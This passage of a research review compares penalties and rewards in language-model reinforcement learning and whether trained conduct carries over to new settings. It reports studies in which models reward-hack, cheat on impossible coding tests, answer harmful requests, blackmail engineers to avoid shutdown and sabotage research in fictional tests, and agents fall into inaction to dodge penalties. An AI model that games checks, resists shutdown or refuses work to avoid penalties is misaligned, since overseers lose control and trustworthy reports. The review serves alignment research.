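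Llama is a cleaner test because random marks lowered its MATH500 score by 5.7 points, so the gain from penalties must have come from marks that identified real mistakes. On the logic tests, however, Llama's scores after penalty-only training were close to its scores after random marks, as we would expect if noise made up nearly all of each update.

Keeping many possible answers open helps only if some of them are right. Penalty-only training kept Qwen's entropy higher, as Zhu and colleagues had found, but on logic puzzles accuracy was lower when entropy fell less.

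### Problems the model never solves

When the weights come from the group average, as in Mu and colleagues' runs, a model trained only on penalties learns nothing from the problems it always fails, even though they supply the most mistakes. Such problems can be common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) drew 16 responses to each problem and found that nearly 45% of the groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35% still were at the end. The logic runs in *Mirage or Method?* had so few groups with both right and wrong responses that the researchers had to repeat those groups to fill a batch. When two rounds of sampling produced no mixed groups, they trained on the second round anyway, although under the usual weighting such a batch leaves the model unchanged.

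The same researchers also trained models on a single puzzle at a time, using both signals. When Qwen had failed every try at the puzzle before training, its reward stayed at zero for 300 steps, and its entropy and response length barely changed. When it had solved the puzzle once or five times in 16 tries, its accuracy on that puzzle rose quickly, and it also improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with penalties alone.

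*NGRPO* (2025) changes the weighting so that groups with only wrong responses still produce an update. It adds an imaginary perfect response to each group before calculating the average. If all eight responses are wrong, each gets a weight of about −0.33 instead of zero. If one of the eight is right, its weight falls from 2.47 to 1.76, and each wrong one's weight goes from −0.35 to −0.50.

Penalizing wrong answers changes the model, but doesn't necessarily teach it to produce right ones. If the chance of a right answer is close to zero, the average update towards right answers is also close to zero, whatever the baseline. The penalties mostly move probability from some wrong answers to others. They could still help if one of the model's new attempts happens to be right, because later training could then reward it.

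*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models did worse when there were more problems for which they produced no right responses, with a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints. The paper treats this as evidence that unsolved problems hold training back. But a better model leaves fewer problems unsolved, so the correlation would appear even if those problems did no harm.

### Strong models that either signal alone can damage

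*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested whether penalties alone work well on any strong model, as they should if existing ability were all that mattered. It used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its larger R1 model. Each trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem.

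The researchers tracked the models' accuracy on every problem from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and counted a change of more than 10 points as an improvement or a decline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on more problems than it declined on, whichever signal it trained with. Qwen3-8B-Base declined on most problems under rewards alone, and under penalties alone its accuracy stayed below 10% on most problems. The DeepSeek model, the strongest of the three, declined substantially with either signal alone.

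Qwen3-8B-Base guessed when trained with rewards alone and wrote garbled text when trained with penalties alone. The researchers attribute the garbled text to repeatedly moving probability away from likely tokens, which eventually raises the probability of irrelevant ones. A lack of mathematical ability can't explain these failures, because the same model reached 84.5% on MATH500 when trained on both signals with DAPO, nearly the same score as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

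To see whether a model was repeating old reasoning or trying something new, the researchers split its responses into short sequences of tokens. They counted how many had already appeared in correct responses and how many had never appeared before. Training only on rewards produced the most repeated phrasing, training only on penalties produced the most new phrasing, and training on both fell in between. The researchers interpret new phrasing as a sign that the model is exploring new reasoning. However, nonsense would also count as new phrasing, so a high count could mean either a new method or a broken model.

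One advantage of penalties was that models trained on them scored higher on held-out problems than models trained on rewards, even though penalties raised accuracy on the training problems more slowly or lowered it faster. This supports Mu and colleagues' finding that penalties preserve performance on new problems, although the DeepSeek model's held-out accuracy still fell with penalties, by less than it did with rewards.

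The software may also contribute to the damage. One program generates the responses and another updates the model, and they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, so even freshly sampled responses are slightly off-policy. The researchers found that penalties widened the gap between the two programs' probabilities, and heavier penalties widened it further. A log-probability penalty pushes hardest on tokens to which the training program assigns a low probability, which could widen the gap.

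### Balancing the two signals

Since neither signal was reliable alone, the researchers varied the balance between them on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They multiplied the weight of either the right or the wrong responses by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and left the other unchanged. Only the ratio of the two weights mattered, so doubling the rewards had about the same effect as halving the penalties. Their optimizer, a version of Adam, probably explains this, because multiplying both weights by the same number barely changes its steps.

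The best result on held-out problems came from weighting rewards half as much as penalties. Heavier rewards sped up learning on the training problems but made the responses shorter and less varied, while heavier penalties slowed learning. In a group-weighted method, where rewards and penalties normally have equal totals, a ratio of one half gives rewards a third of the total weight. Le Roux and colleagues, using older responses, also got their best results by weighting rewards less than penalties, with rewards at 10% to 20% of the total.

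The balance also depends on which tokens get more weight. In the four-answer example, rewarding a rare right answer raised entropy and penalizing a rare wrong one lowered it. The researchers found the same pattern with tokens in real responses. Entropy rose when they put more weight on unlikely tokens in right responses or likely tokens in wrong ones, and fell when they did the reverse.

They used this in a method called A3PO, which starts by doubling the weight on the least likely 20% of tokens in right responses and the most likely 20% in wrong ones. The extra weight falls steadily to zero over 200 steps, because keeping it longer made training unstable. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, a science test and a coding test. Weighted-REINFORCE is Zhu and colleagues' method of keeping a tenth of the reward.

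| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.0 | 42.5 | 58.9 |
| DAPO | 36.3 | 44.1 | 60.1 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 37.4 | 45.3 | 60.9 |
| A3PO | 40.4 | 48.7 | 63.4 |

A3PO was best on all three models. The researchers also tested its parts on Qwen3-8B-Base, using only the mathematics tests. The full method averaged 53.2, compared with 50.8 without the extra rewards, 50.8 without the extra penalties, and 48.3 without either, so the two contributed equally. All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tested each model every five steps and reported the version with the best average on the same tests. This also favours methods whose scores fluctuate more.

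### Which mistakes are worth learning from

Penalizing an obviously bad answer may teach a model little, because the model would seldom give that answer. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* compared three kinds of wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly from a grade-school science test called ARC. The first kind was a near miss, such as "salt water" when the question asked which substance is a compound and the right answer was table salt. Irrelevant answers came from other science questions, and unrelated answers came from a different test.

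Mistral-7B, an open model, scored 60.0% before fine-tuning, 66.3% after fine-tuning on right answers, and 81.2% when wrong answers were used as well. The number of wrong answers mattered most between 64 and 256 examples, where one wrong answer could improve accuracy ten times as much as one right answer. Doubling the wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, while doubling the right answers added less than one point. Wrong answers that were almost right helped most, but even unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%.

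However, this experiment did not use penalties. The researchers trained one copy of the model on right answers and a separate copy on wrong ones, raising the probability of the examples in each case. At test time they chose the option with the largest gap between the two log-probabilities. The result is therefore not direct evidence about penalty-only training, and it is weaker evidence against the suppression view than it first appears. Comparing the two copies may help by cancelling factors that make an answer likely regardless of its truth, such as common wording, which would explain why even irrelevant text was useful.

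The researchers think a few hundred wrong answers can't give the model the facts it needs for the test questions. They believe the model already has the knowledge, and the wrong answers help separate it from plausible alternatives. This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues say about penalties, although the method is different.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested a similar idea with real penalties. They trained a model in reverse, rewarding it for wrong answers with correct formatting and convincing reasoning. They then used its responses as the rejected half of DPO pairs, with the target model's own right responses as the preferred half. The target models had already been through reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests. (It uses the mean of the seven scores, because the averages printed in the paper divide the same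 totals by eight.)

| Training after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO with convincing wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Training with ordinary wrong answers made every model worse, while training with convincing ones improved every model by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Those gains are too small to be strong evidence, and they are below the 2.03% improvement that the abstract reports. The difference between the two kinds of wrong answer is clearer, especially for the smaller Qwen model.

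Penalizing a convincing solution helps only if the solution is wrong. Di and colleagues found that labeling correct solutions as rejected did more harm than using unconvincing mistakes. When they stopped requiring rejected responses to be wrong, DPO lowered the average score of a Qwen model on five mathematics tests from 33.3 to 27.0. The full method, which kept this requirement, raised the average to 34.5. The model had not previously been trained with reinforcement learning.

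### Sound steps inside wrong answers

A label that is correct for a whole response can be wrong for some of its parts. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model adds the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. The model correctly finds 14 terms, from 105 to 196, but adds 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, and so gets a total of 2,093. It then adds the terms one at a time and gets the right total, 2,107, but later returns to the faulty calculation and answers 2,093. Penalizing this response lowers the probability of the correct addition as well as the mistake.

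The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Base on 19,000 long solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to test whether wrong responses contain anything worth learning. They trained one version only on solutions with correct final answers and another only on solutions to the same problems with wrong final answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for comparison | 10.00 | 13.33 |
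| Trained on right solutions | 52.75 | 39.42 |
| Trained on wrong solutions | 41.67 | 34.00 |

Training a model to imitate wrong solutions brought most of the improvement that right ones did. The model could still learn from them how to check its work and try another approach, and these habits may matter more than the final answer. It also matters that the solutions came from a stronger source. When Di and colleagues fine-tuned their models on wrong reasoning after reinforcement learning, average scores fell by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Those models had already learned to reason from their earlier training, so they had less to gain from copying flawed solutions.

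A penalty on wrong responses might work better if it spared any useful reasoning they contain. Yang, Ye and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of about 2,000 problems from a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. They divided the wrong responses into steps and had two judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a model trained to grade mathematical steps, mark each step as sound or faulty. Both judges agreed that 22% of the tokens in wrong responses were sound. Using Claude's judgments alone raised the figure to 55%, so the estimate depends heavily on the judge.

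They then halved the penalty on steps that both judges accepted. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests and a coding test was 66.1 before training, 67.4 with the full penalty and 68.5 with the reduced one. Fine-tuning on right responses alone lowered it to 64.6. Reducing the penalty on sound steps added about one point, so penalizing them fully did not ruin training. The full penalty may still work because it also falls on wrong responses that lack the sound step. With enough fresh samples, a step that makes a right answer more likely gains probability on average even when every update is a penalty.

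### How much noise explains

If P is the chance of a right response, the simple noise calculation predicts that penalty-only training needs about (1 − P)/P times as many responses as reward-only training to estimate the same average update equally well. Penalties alone should therefore work poorly when P is small. The table uses each model's score before training as a rough value for P.

| Model and task | P | Responses needed, relative to reward-only | Reward-only score | Penalty-only score |
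|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 0.408 | 1.5 times | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 0.325 | 2 times | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 0.015 | 66 times | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.008 | 124 times | 13.0 | 0.0 |

The prediction broadly matches the pattern. Rewards and penalties do about equally well when the predicted difference is small, and penalties fail when it is very large. DAPO's group weighting changes the exact figures but not which signal has the advantage.

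The calculation explains the results for strong models less well. It predicts that penalties should be the less noisy signal for the DeepSeek model, which agrees with the better scores penalties produced on held-out problems. But it predicts that a noisy signal only slows learning, whereas this model lost accuracy when trained on either signal alone. Noise might still reduce accuracy, because random changes to shared parameters seldom improve a well-trained model. The calculation also doesn't easily explain why Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess. A guess is usually right less often than a worked solution, so the average update should discourage guessing. But reward-only training reinforces the correct guesses it samples and never penalizes the wrong ones, which can pull a model away from the average update.

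The SynLogic results have other possible explanations. Group weighting makes the average reward-only step much larger than the average penalty-only step on hard problems, so penalties may have moved the model too little in 300 steps. A longer run might have shown progress, so *Mirage or Method?* can't distinguish slow learning from none. Formatting is a less likely cause, because neither model improved on SynLogic when the researchers rewarded only correct formatting.

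Right answers can also make a model look more capable than it is. Rahman and colleagues found that some models quickly reached high rewards by giving right answers that their written reasoning didn't support. These models learned little that transferred to new problems, even though their responses remained varied. Fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning restored the transfer. Further pretraining on text rich in reasoning strengthened the effect but couldn't replace the worked examples. Rahman and colleagues studied scarce, noisy or self-generated rewards, and didn't test whether the same preparation would make penalty-only training work on problems like SynLogic's.

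## Whether a penalty carries over to situations it never covered

Developers penalize unwanted conduct as well as wrong answers, and they usually want to change more than the specific act they penalize. Suppose a developer penalizes a model for falsely claiming to have run a test. The model might stop making that claim in new conversations, make fewer false claims of other kinds, stay honest when it works on its own with software tools, or become more honest in general. There is good evidence for the first of these effects but much less for the others.

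### Penalties on actions that a program can check

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or making phone calls. Some rules for agents have no bearing on whether a task succeeds, such as not calling people outside business hours. Training that rewards only success can't teach these rules, and breaking them often makes success more likely. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tried to teach such rules by adding three things to the usual reward for success:

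- A program checks every action against fixed rules and penalizes the tokens of any action that breaks one.
- The program also gives a credit when the agent does what a rule requires, such as completing a check before it acts.
- Training includes a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, so that the agent has something to earn credit for.

The tests used small system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules included checking that a required condition holds before acting, not repeating a request right after a refusal, and reading something before changing it. Agents trained only on success solved new versions of these tasks but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. With the added signals, agents followed the rules in nearly every attempt and their success rate stayed high. This held for models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

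Li and Shi also trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, where an agent runs real commands and the penalty covers destructive ones, such as deleting a database. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Measure | Rewarded for success only | With the added signals |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

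The agent went from roughly one violation per productive action to one per 20, so it did not comply simply by doing less. But it solved few tasks under either kind of training, and Li and Shi say they still need to test the method on a more capable model. They also disclose that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction. The paper reports three repeat runs on the small tasks in one place and five in another.

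The penalty alone, without the credit for compliant actions and the demonstrations, did not reliably produce agents that both followed the rules and solved the tasks. Demonstrations can be necessary when the model never takes the compliant action on its own. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file, and the software reported success even when nothing had changed. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt stated the rule, so a credit for reading it had nothing to reinforce. A single demonstration led to perfect success on new versions of the task.

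Xiaomi pairs the two signals in a similar way. When a passing response contains a faulty tool call, training moves reward from the faulty tokens to the rest of the response.

These results show that a penalty can carry over to new cases of the same act, at least when combined with rewards. They don't show that it carries over to other acts, because Li and Shi counted the same kinds of violation that they penalized. Their method also needs rules that a program can check exactly, and no program can do that for deception or manipulation. When they had a 1.7-billion-parameter model judge its own violations instead, it caught all of them, but about 6% of its flags were wrong. Training on its judgments left 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 for the exact rules. Even with the exact rules, success in this test averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one run that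 always succeeded and two that never did would produce.

### When the safest response is to do nothing

A penalty can also carry over too far and teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose success adds 1 to the score, each violation subtracts 0.5, and an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts and breaks one rule per attempt. Its average score is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and it can raise that to zero by doing nothing. Acting without violations would score 0.1, but a model that hasn't learned to do that will learn inaction first. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time averages 0.4 even with its violations, so doing nothing would lower its score. Adding a reward for compliant actions helps the weaker agent because it makes careful attempts score higher than inaction.

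Li and Shi call this the inaction trap and demonstrated it in theorem proving, where a program checks each step of a formal proof. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with each of five signals. With only a penalty for failed steps, the model's success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. No run collapsed with the three signals that used rewards without penalties. When the penalty was combined with a credit for progress, two runs collapsed and the third succeeded completely.

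This seems to contradict the mathematics experiments, in which models improved by training only on their wrong answers. The results probably differ because the penalties cover different things. A blank answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, so the model can't avoid the penalty by not trying. But if the penalty covers only failed proof steps, the model can avoid it by not attempting the proof.

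Similarly, a model can usually avoid penalties on its conduct without behaving as intended. In a simulated airline help desk, Li and Shi penalized violations of general rules, such as confirming before calling the booking system. The model stopped making the risky calls altogether, and its reward fell sharply. Rules derived from the airline's own policy avoided this but did no better than training on success alone.

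A penalty sometimes has a useful effect on behaviour it doesn't cover. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) trained models to answer questions from supplied documents and to decline when the documents don't contain the answer. When the researchers removed a penalty for bad citations, the models answered nearly every question, including many they should have declined. On one dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model's score for declining the right questions fell from 68.0 to 22.8. The citation penalty probably encouraged declining because a model that declines can't cite anything wrongly. This incentive explains the effect without assuming that the model learned a general principle about evidence.

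A penalty on invalid outputs can also affect the variety of valid ones, which is harder to explain. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared rewards of −1 and 0 for invalid outputs and kept everything else the same. The penalty made no significant difference to a Llama model that already produced few invalid outputs. Without the penalty, however, Qwen 2.5 14B came to use essentially the same structure for every input.

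Several penalties at once can overwhelm the reward. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write social media posts about news articles. After about 100 steps, the model gave only the article's title and link, and all eight responses to a prompt were identical. The researchers penalized similar responses, and when the model began repeating phrases within each response, they penalized that too. As the penalties accumulated, the model began copying its prompts and then its general instructions.

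By then, five kinds of penalty could apply to the same response. They totaled 0.85 to 1.0, while positive rewards were typically 0.1 to 0.8. One of the penalties was for copying the prompt, but the model still copied it. Krishnan and Evans conclude that the model was learning to avoid penalties rather than earn rewards, and they cut the penalties by 60% to 75%.

Their account is an anecdote about a very small model, and they also reworded the instructions, so the penalties may not be the only cause. Their figures also conflict, because the report gives 0.85 as both the total penalty that caused the problem and the total after the cut. They recommend that penalties add up to no more than half of a typical reward, which a total of 0.85 would exceed.

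### Twenty penalties and counting

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automated the process of penalizing one bad habit after another to see what happens. They were trying to reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. They trained a Qwen model to write replies for a clinical counsellor and, separately, to write short stories. In both cases a reward model supplied the main score.

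Every five steps, another language model read 32 recent responses with their scores. It looked for flaws that the higher-scoring responses shared, and it could add one new penalty to a list. A judge model checked every response against the list, and each match lowered the reward by 0.5. The system dropped a penalty once no response in a sample triggered it.

In counselling, 20 penalties were introduced over 200 steps. Baldo and colleagues list them by date, and the table groups them by subject.

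| Penalized habit | Steps at which penalties entered |
|---|---|
| Unrequested explanations of how a technique works or why a symptom matters | 25, 57, 102, 162, 177 |
| Long, multiple or menu-style questions | 15, 37, 97 |
| Elaborately restating what the patient said | 30, 117 |
| Hedging before an observation or question | 87, 112 |
| Reassurance that an exercise will be easy | 167, 182 |
| Other habits | 5, 47, 62, 72, 152, 187 |

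Most of these habits are minor in a single reply but become a problem when they spread to many. The rarer ones disappeared within a few steps. The most common ones persisted at low rates until the end, and near variants of penalized habits kept appearing. Six penalties were added in the first 50 steps and six in the last 50, so the need for new ones showed no sign of ending.

The pattern resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an agent replaces a banned plan with the closest one still allowed. But the list could also have grown because the system added at most one penalty per round, so some habits may have been present long before it noticed them. Baldo and colleagues tracked one habit in a way that helps separate these explanations. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that started with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, it rose in the same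 way until step 47, when the system added a penalty on filler openings that gives "Okay, so" as an example. The five earlier penalties, aimed mostly at wordy replies, apparently neither slowed nor sped up the rise. The new habit therefore doesn't look like a replacement for the ones they penalized, but the penalties didn't carry over to it either.

In the story-writing runs, the system penalized excessive length at step 25, later dropped the penalty, and had to restore it at step 45. The reward model still gave high scores to long stories, so without the penalty the model was again rewarded for writing them.

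The penalties improved quality. The table gives outside benchmark scores, which run from 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for writing. The best score is the highest reached at any point in training.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

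With the penalty, quality still fell after its peak, but by much less. Two other judge models also rated the penalized version higher in counselling. The unpenalized model's replies showed more than four of the listed habits on average, compared with fewer than two for the penalized model. That comparison is biased toward the penalized model because the list contains only habits that the system found and penalized during that model's training.

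The researchers then tried to fix the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original training set of roughly 30,000. In each new pair, the rejected reply showed a penalized habit. A new policy trained on the corrected reward model still learned to exploit it, mostly in different ways from before. The corrected model predicted which reply people preferred about as accurately as the original (78.6% versus 78.5%).

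This supports the view that penalties only suppress what they hit, at least where a flawed reward keeps reinforcing the neighbouring behaviour.

### When training rewards misconduct

Rewarding a model for one kind of misconduct can lead to very different kinds. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier studies of this, including one of reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). In these studies, models that learned a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, began giving harmful advice, behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety research.

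The spread is not always so wide. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a set of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. This "character training" used documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded following the rules. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules and compared it with a copy that had not received the character training.

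In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems and penalized them for answering the same requests in plain form. In a model without character training, the share of rewritten requests that received a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. Character-trained models reached 60% by then and roughly matched the other model by step 120. When the researchers kept rewarding models for following the original rules on some of the other prompts, harmful answers still reached 65%.

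The model without character training also gave somewhat more harmful answers to requests rewritten as code, but hardly any more to plain requests. The penalty on plain requests therefore worked on those requests but did not carry over to the rewritten ones. This is weak evidence about penalties in general, because training directly rewarded harmful answers to the rewritten requests.

The character-trained models still remembered the rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first wrote reasoning that argued the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the other model. Developers can notice the problem by reading that reasoning, but penalizing models for what they write there has made them reveal such problems less often, while some of the conduct continued.

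The other experiment rewarded the models in coding environments that they could pass by cheating. The model without character training went from cheating 3% of the time to 38% on one set of impossible coding tasks, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat there. But on a set of short written tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the other model. Character training therefore kept some of its effect outside the setting where cheating was rewarded.

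These models took harmful actions more often in a simulated workplace after learning to answer harmful requests, but none developed the severe, general misalignment that some earlier studies found. The results come from one 20-billion-parameter model, and the researchers ran the character training only once for each version of the rules.

### From conversations to agents

Safety training that uses only conversations may not affect how a model behaves as an agent. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. They attribute most of this misbehavior to gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. That training had been enough for models that people used mostly for chat.

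Anthropic's *teaching claude why*, a shorter account of this work, describes a scaled-down version of the usual training on a smaller model. The model's rate of misconduct as an agent fell only slightly, then levelled off early in training. Here, the chat training had failed to cover the agentic setting, and it was not an attempt to correct misconduct that earlier training had rewarded.

Khursheed and colleagues came closer to testing a correction. While the coding environments rewarded cheating, they filled about a quarter of each training step with single-turn questions about the rules, including some about not gaming a metric, and rewarded answers that followed the rules. The models cheated just as much on the impossible coding tasks, so the training did not carry over from conversation to coding. But because it ran alongside the rewarded misconduct, the result doesn't show what corrective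 training would do afterwards.

The gap between chat and agentic settings may be partly due to how the prompts look. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to their chat training and varied the opening instructions, without changing the user's request. Misconduct in the agentic tests fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the request. A model may learn to behave well in prompts that resemble its safety training, and a few superficial changes to that training can make it resemble more kinds of prompts.

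They also found that the effects of training on conversations could carry over to agentic tests when the content was right. They trained a model on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant takes no action and uses no tools, but the training cut misconduct in the agentic tests to around 1%.

### Examples of avoidance and examples with reasons

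Kutasov and colleagues compared the advice examples with other sets of examples by training Claude Sonnet 4 on each and measuring how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional tests.

| Training examples | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The assistant avoids misconduct in cases like the tests | 15% |
| The assistant also explains the values behind its choice | about 3% |
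| The same, with about three times as much text | about 1% |
| The assistant advises a user with a dilemma | about 1% |
| The advice examples, without a final rewrite of each answer | 19% |

Training the model on about 10,000 cases in which the assistant resisted temptation had surprisingly little effect, although the cases closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons helped far more. The advice examples matched the best result using about 3 million tokens of text instead of 85 million.

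Low misconduct rates on these tests did not always mean better behavior elsewhere. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, while training on the advice examples gave the best overall result on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the test-like cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

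The training used no penalties, so these results are not evidence against them. All the examples in the table show acceptable behaviour, and training raised their probability. The table compares examples that show only what the assistant refrained from doing with examples that also show why. The last row suggests that the quality of the writing matters as well as the reasons. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants the model to have, and leaving out that step removed nearly all of the benefit.

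Other researchers disagree about how much reasons matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the intended rules, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on. So how far an example carries over depends partly on what the model has already learned about why people want that behaviour.

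Khursheed and colleagues found that giving reasons for the rules made almost no difference in their own experiments. One version of the rules gave no reason, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from a preference for American interests. All three models learned to break the rules at similar rates. An explanation based on national interest may be a poor test of whether good reasons help, and the later rewards for misconduct may have overwhelmed any difference.

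### Rewards for good conduct, and the missing comparison

The best evidence that training on conduct can carry over widely comes from rewarding good behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, generated difficult conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and business, that called for 15 traits, including honesty, caution and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on ordinary data only.

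The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health advice, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores fell significantly on three tests. In a stricter experiment, the researchers used only conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects, where it improved on 17 of 19 tests. It avoided cheating on 40.0% of impossible coding tasks, up from 13.6%, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. A small gain in general alignment was not statistically significant.

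The models with the new training also kept better alignment scores than the comparison model after the researchers fine-tuned them to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that such training changes general traits, so that improving one kind of conduct improves others. If so, scores on different alignment tests should rise and fall together. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between tests was only 0.107. That is higher than chance would produce, but a model could still improve greatly on one kind of conduct and hardly at all on another.

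Comparing these results with the evolving penalties doesn't establish that rewards carry over and penalties don't. No study found so far trains one copy of a model only on rewards for good conduct and another only on penalties for the corresponding bad conduct, then tests both in new situations. The closest is Li and Shi's theorem-proving experiment, but it concerns success at a task rather than conduct, and the model could avoid the penalty by not trying.

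Jagadeesh and colleagues' training also involved penalties. The criteria for each conversation described both what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid. If their method used an average as the baseline, as most do, it penalized below-average responses too.

The studies also differ in how wide a range of behavior they rewarded or penalized. The OpenAI conversations covered many forms of honesty and caution, while the penalties covered specific acts, such as deleting a database or opening a reply with "Okay". Rewarding good responses and penalizing bad ones have the same average effect when every response is one or the other, so a broad signal could carry over further than a narrow one whether it is a reward or a penalty. Some of the apparent advantage of rewards may therefore come from the habit of describing good conduct more broadly than bad conduct.
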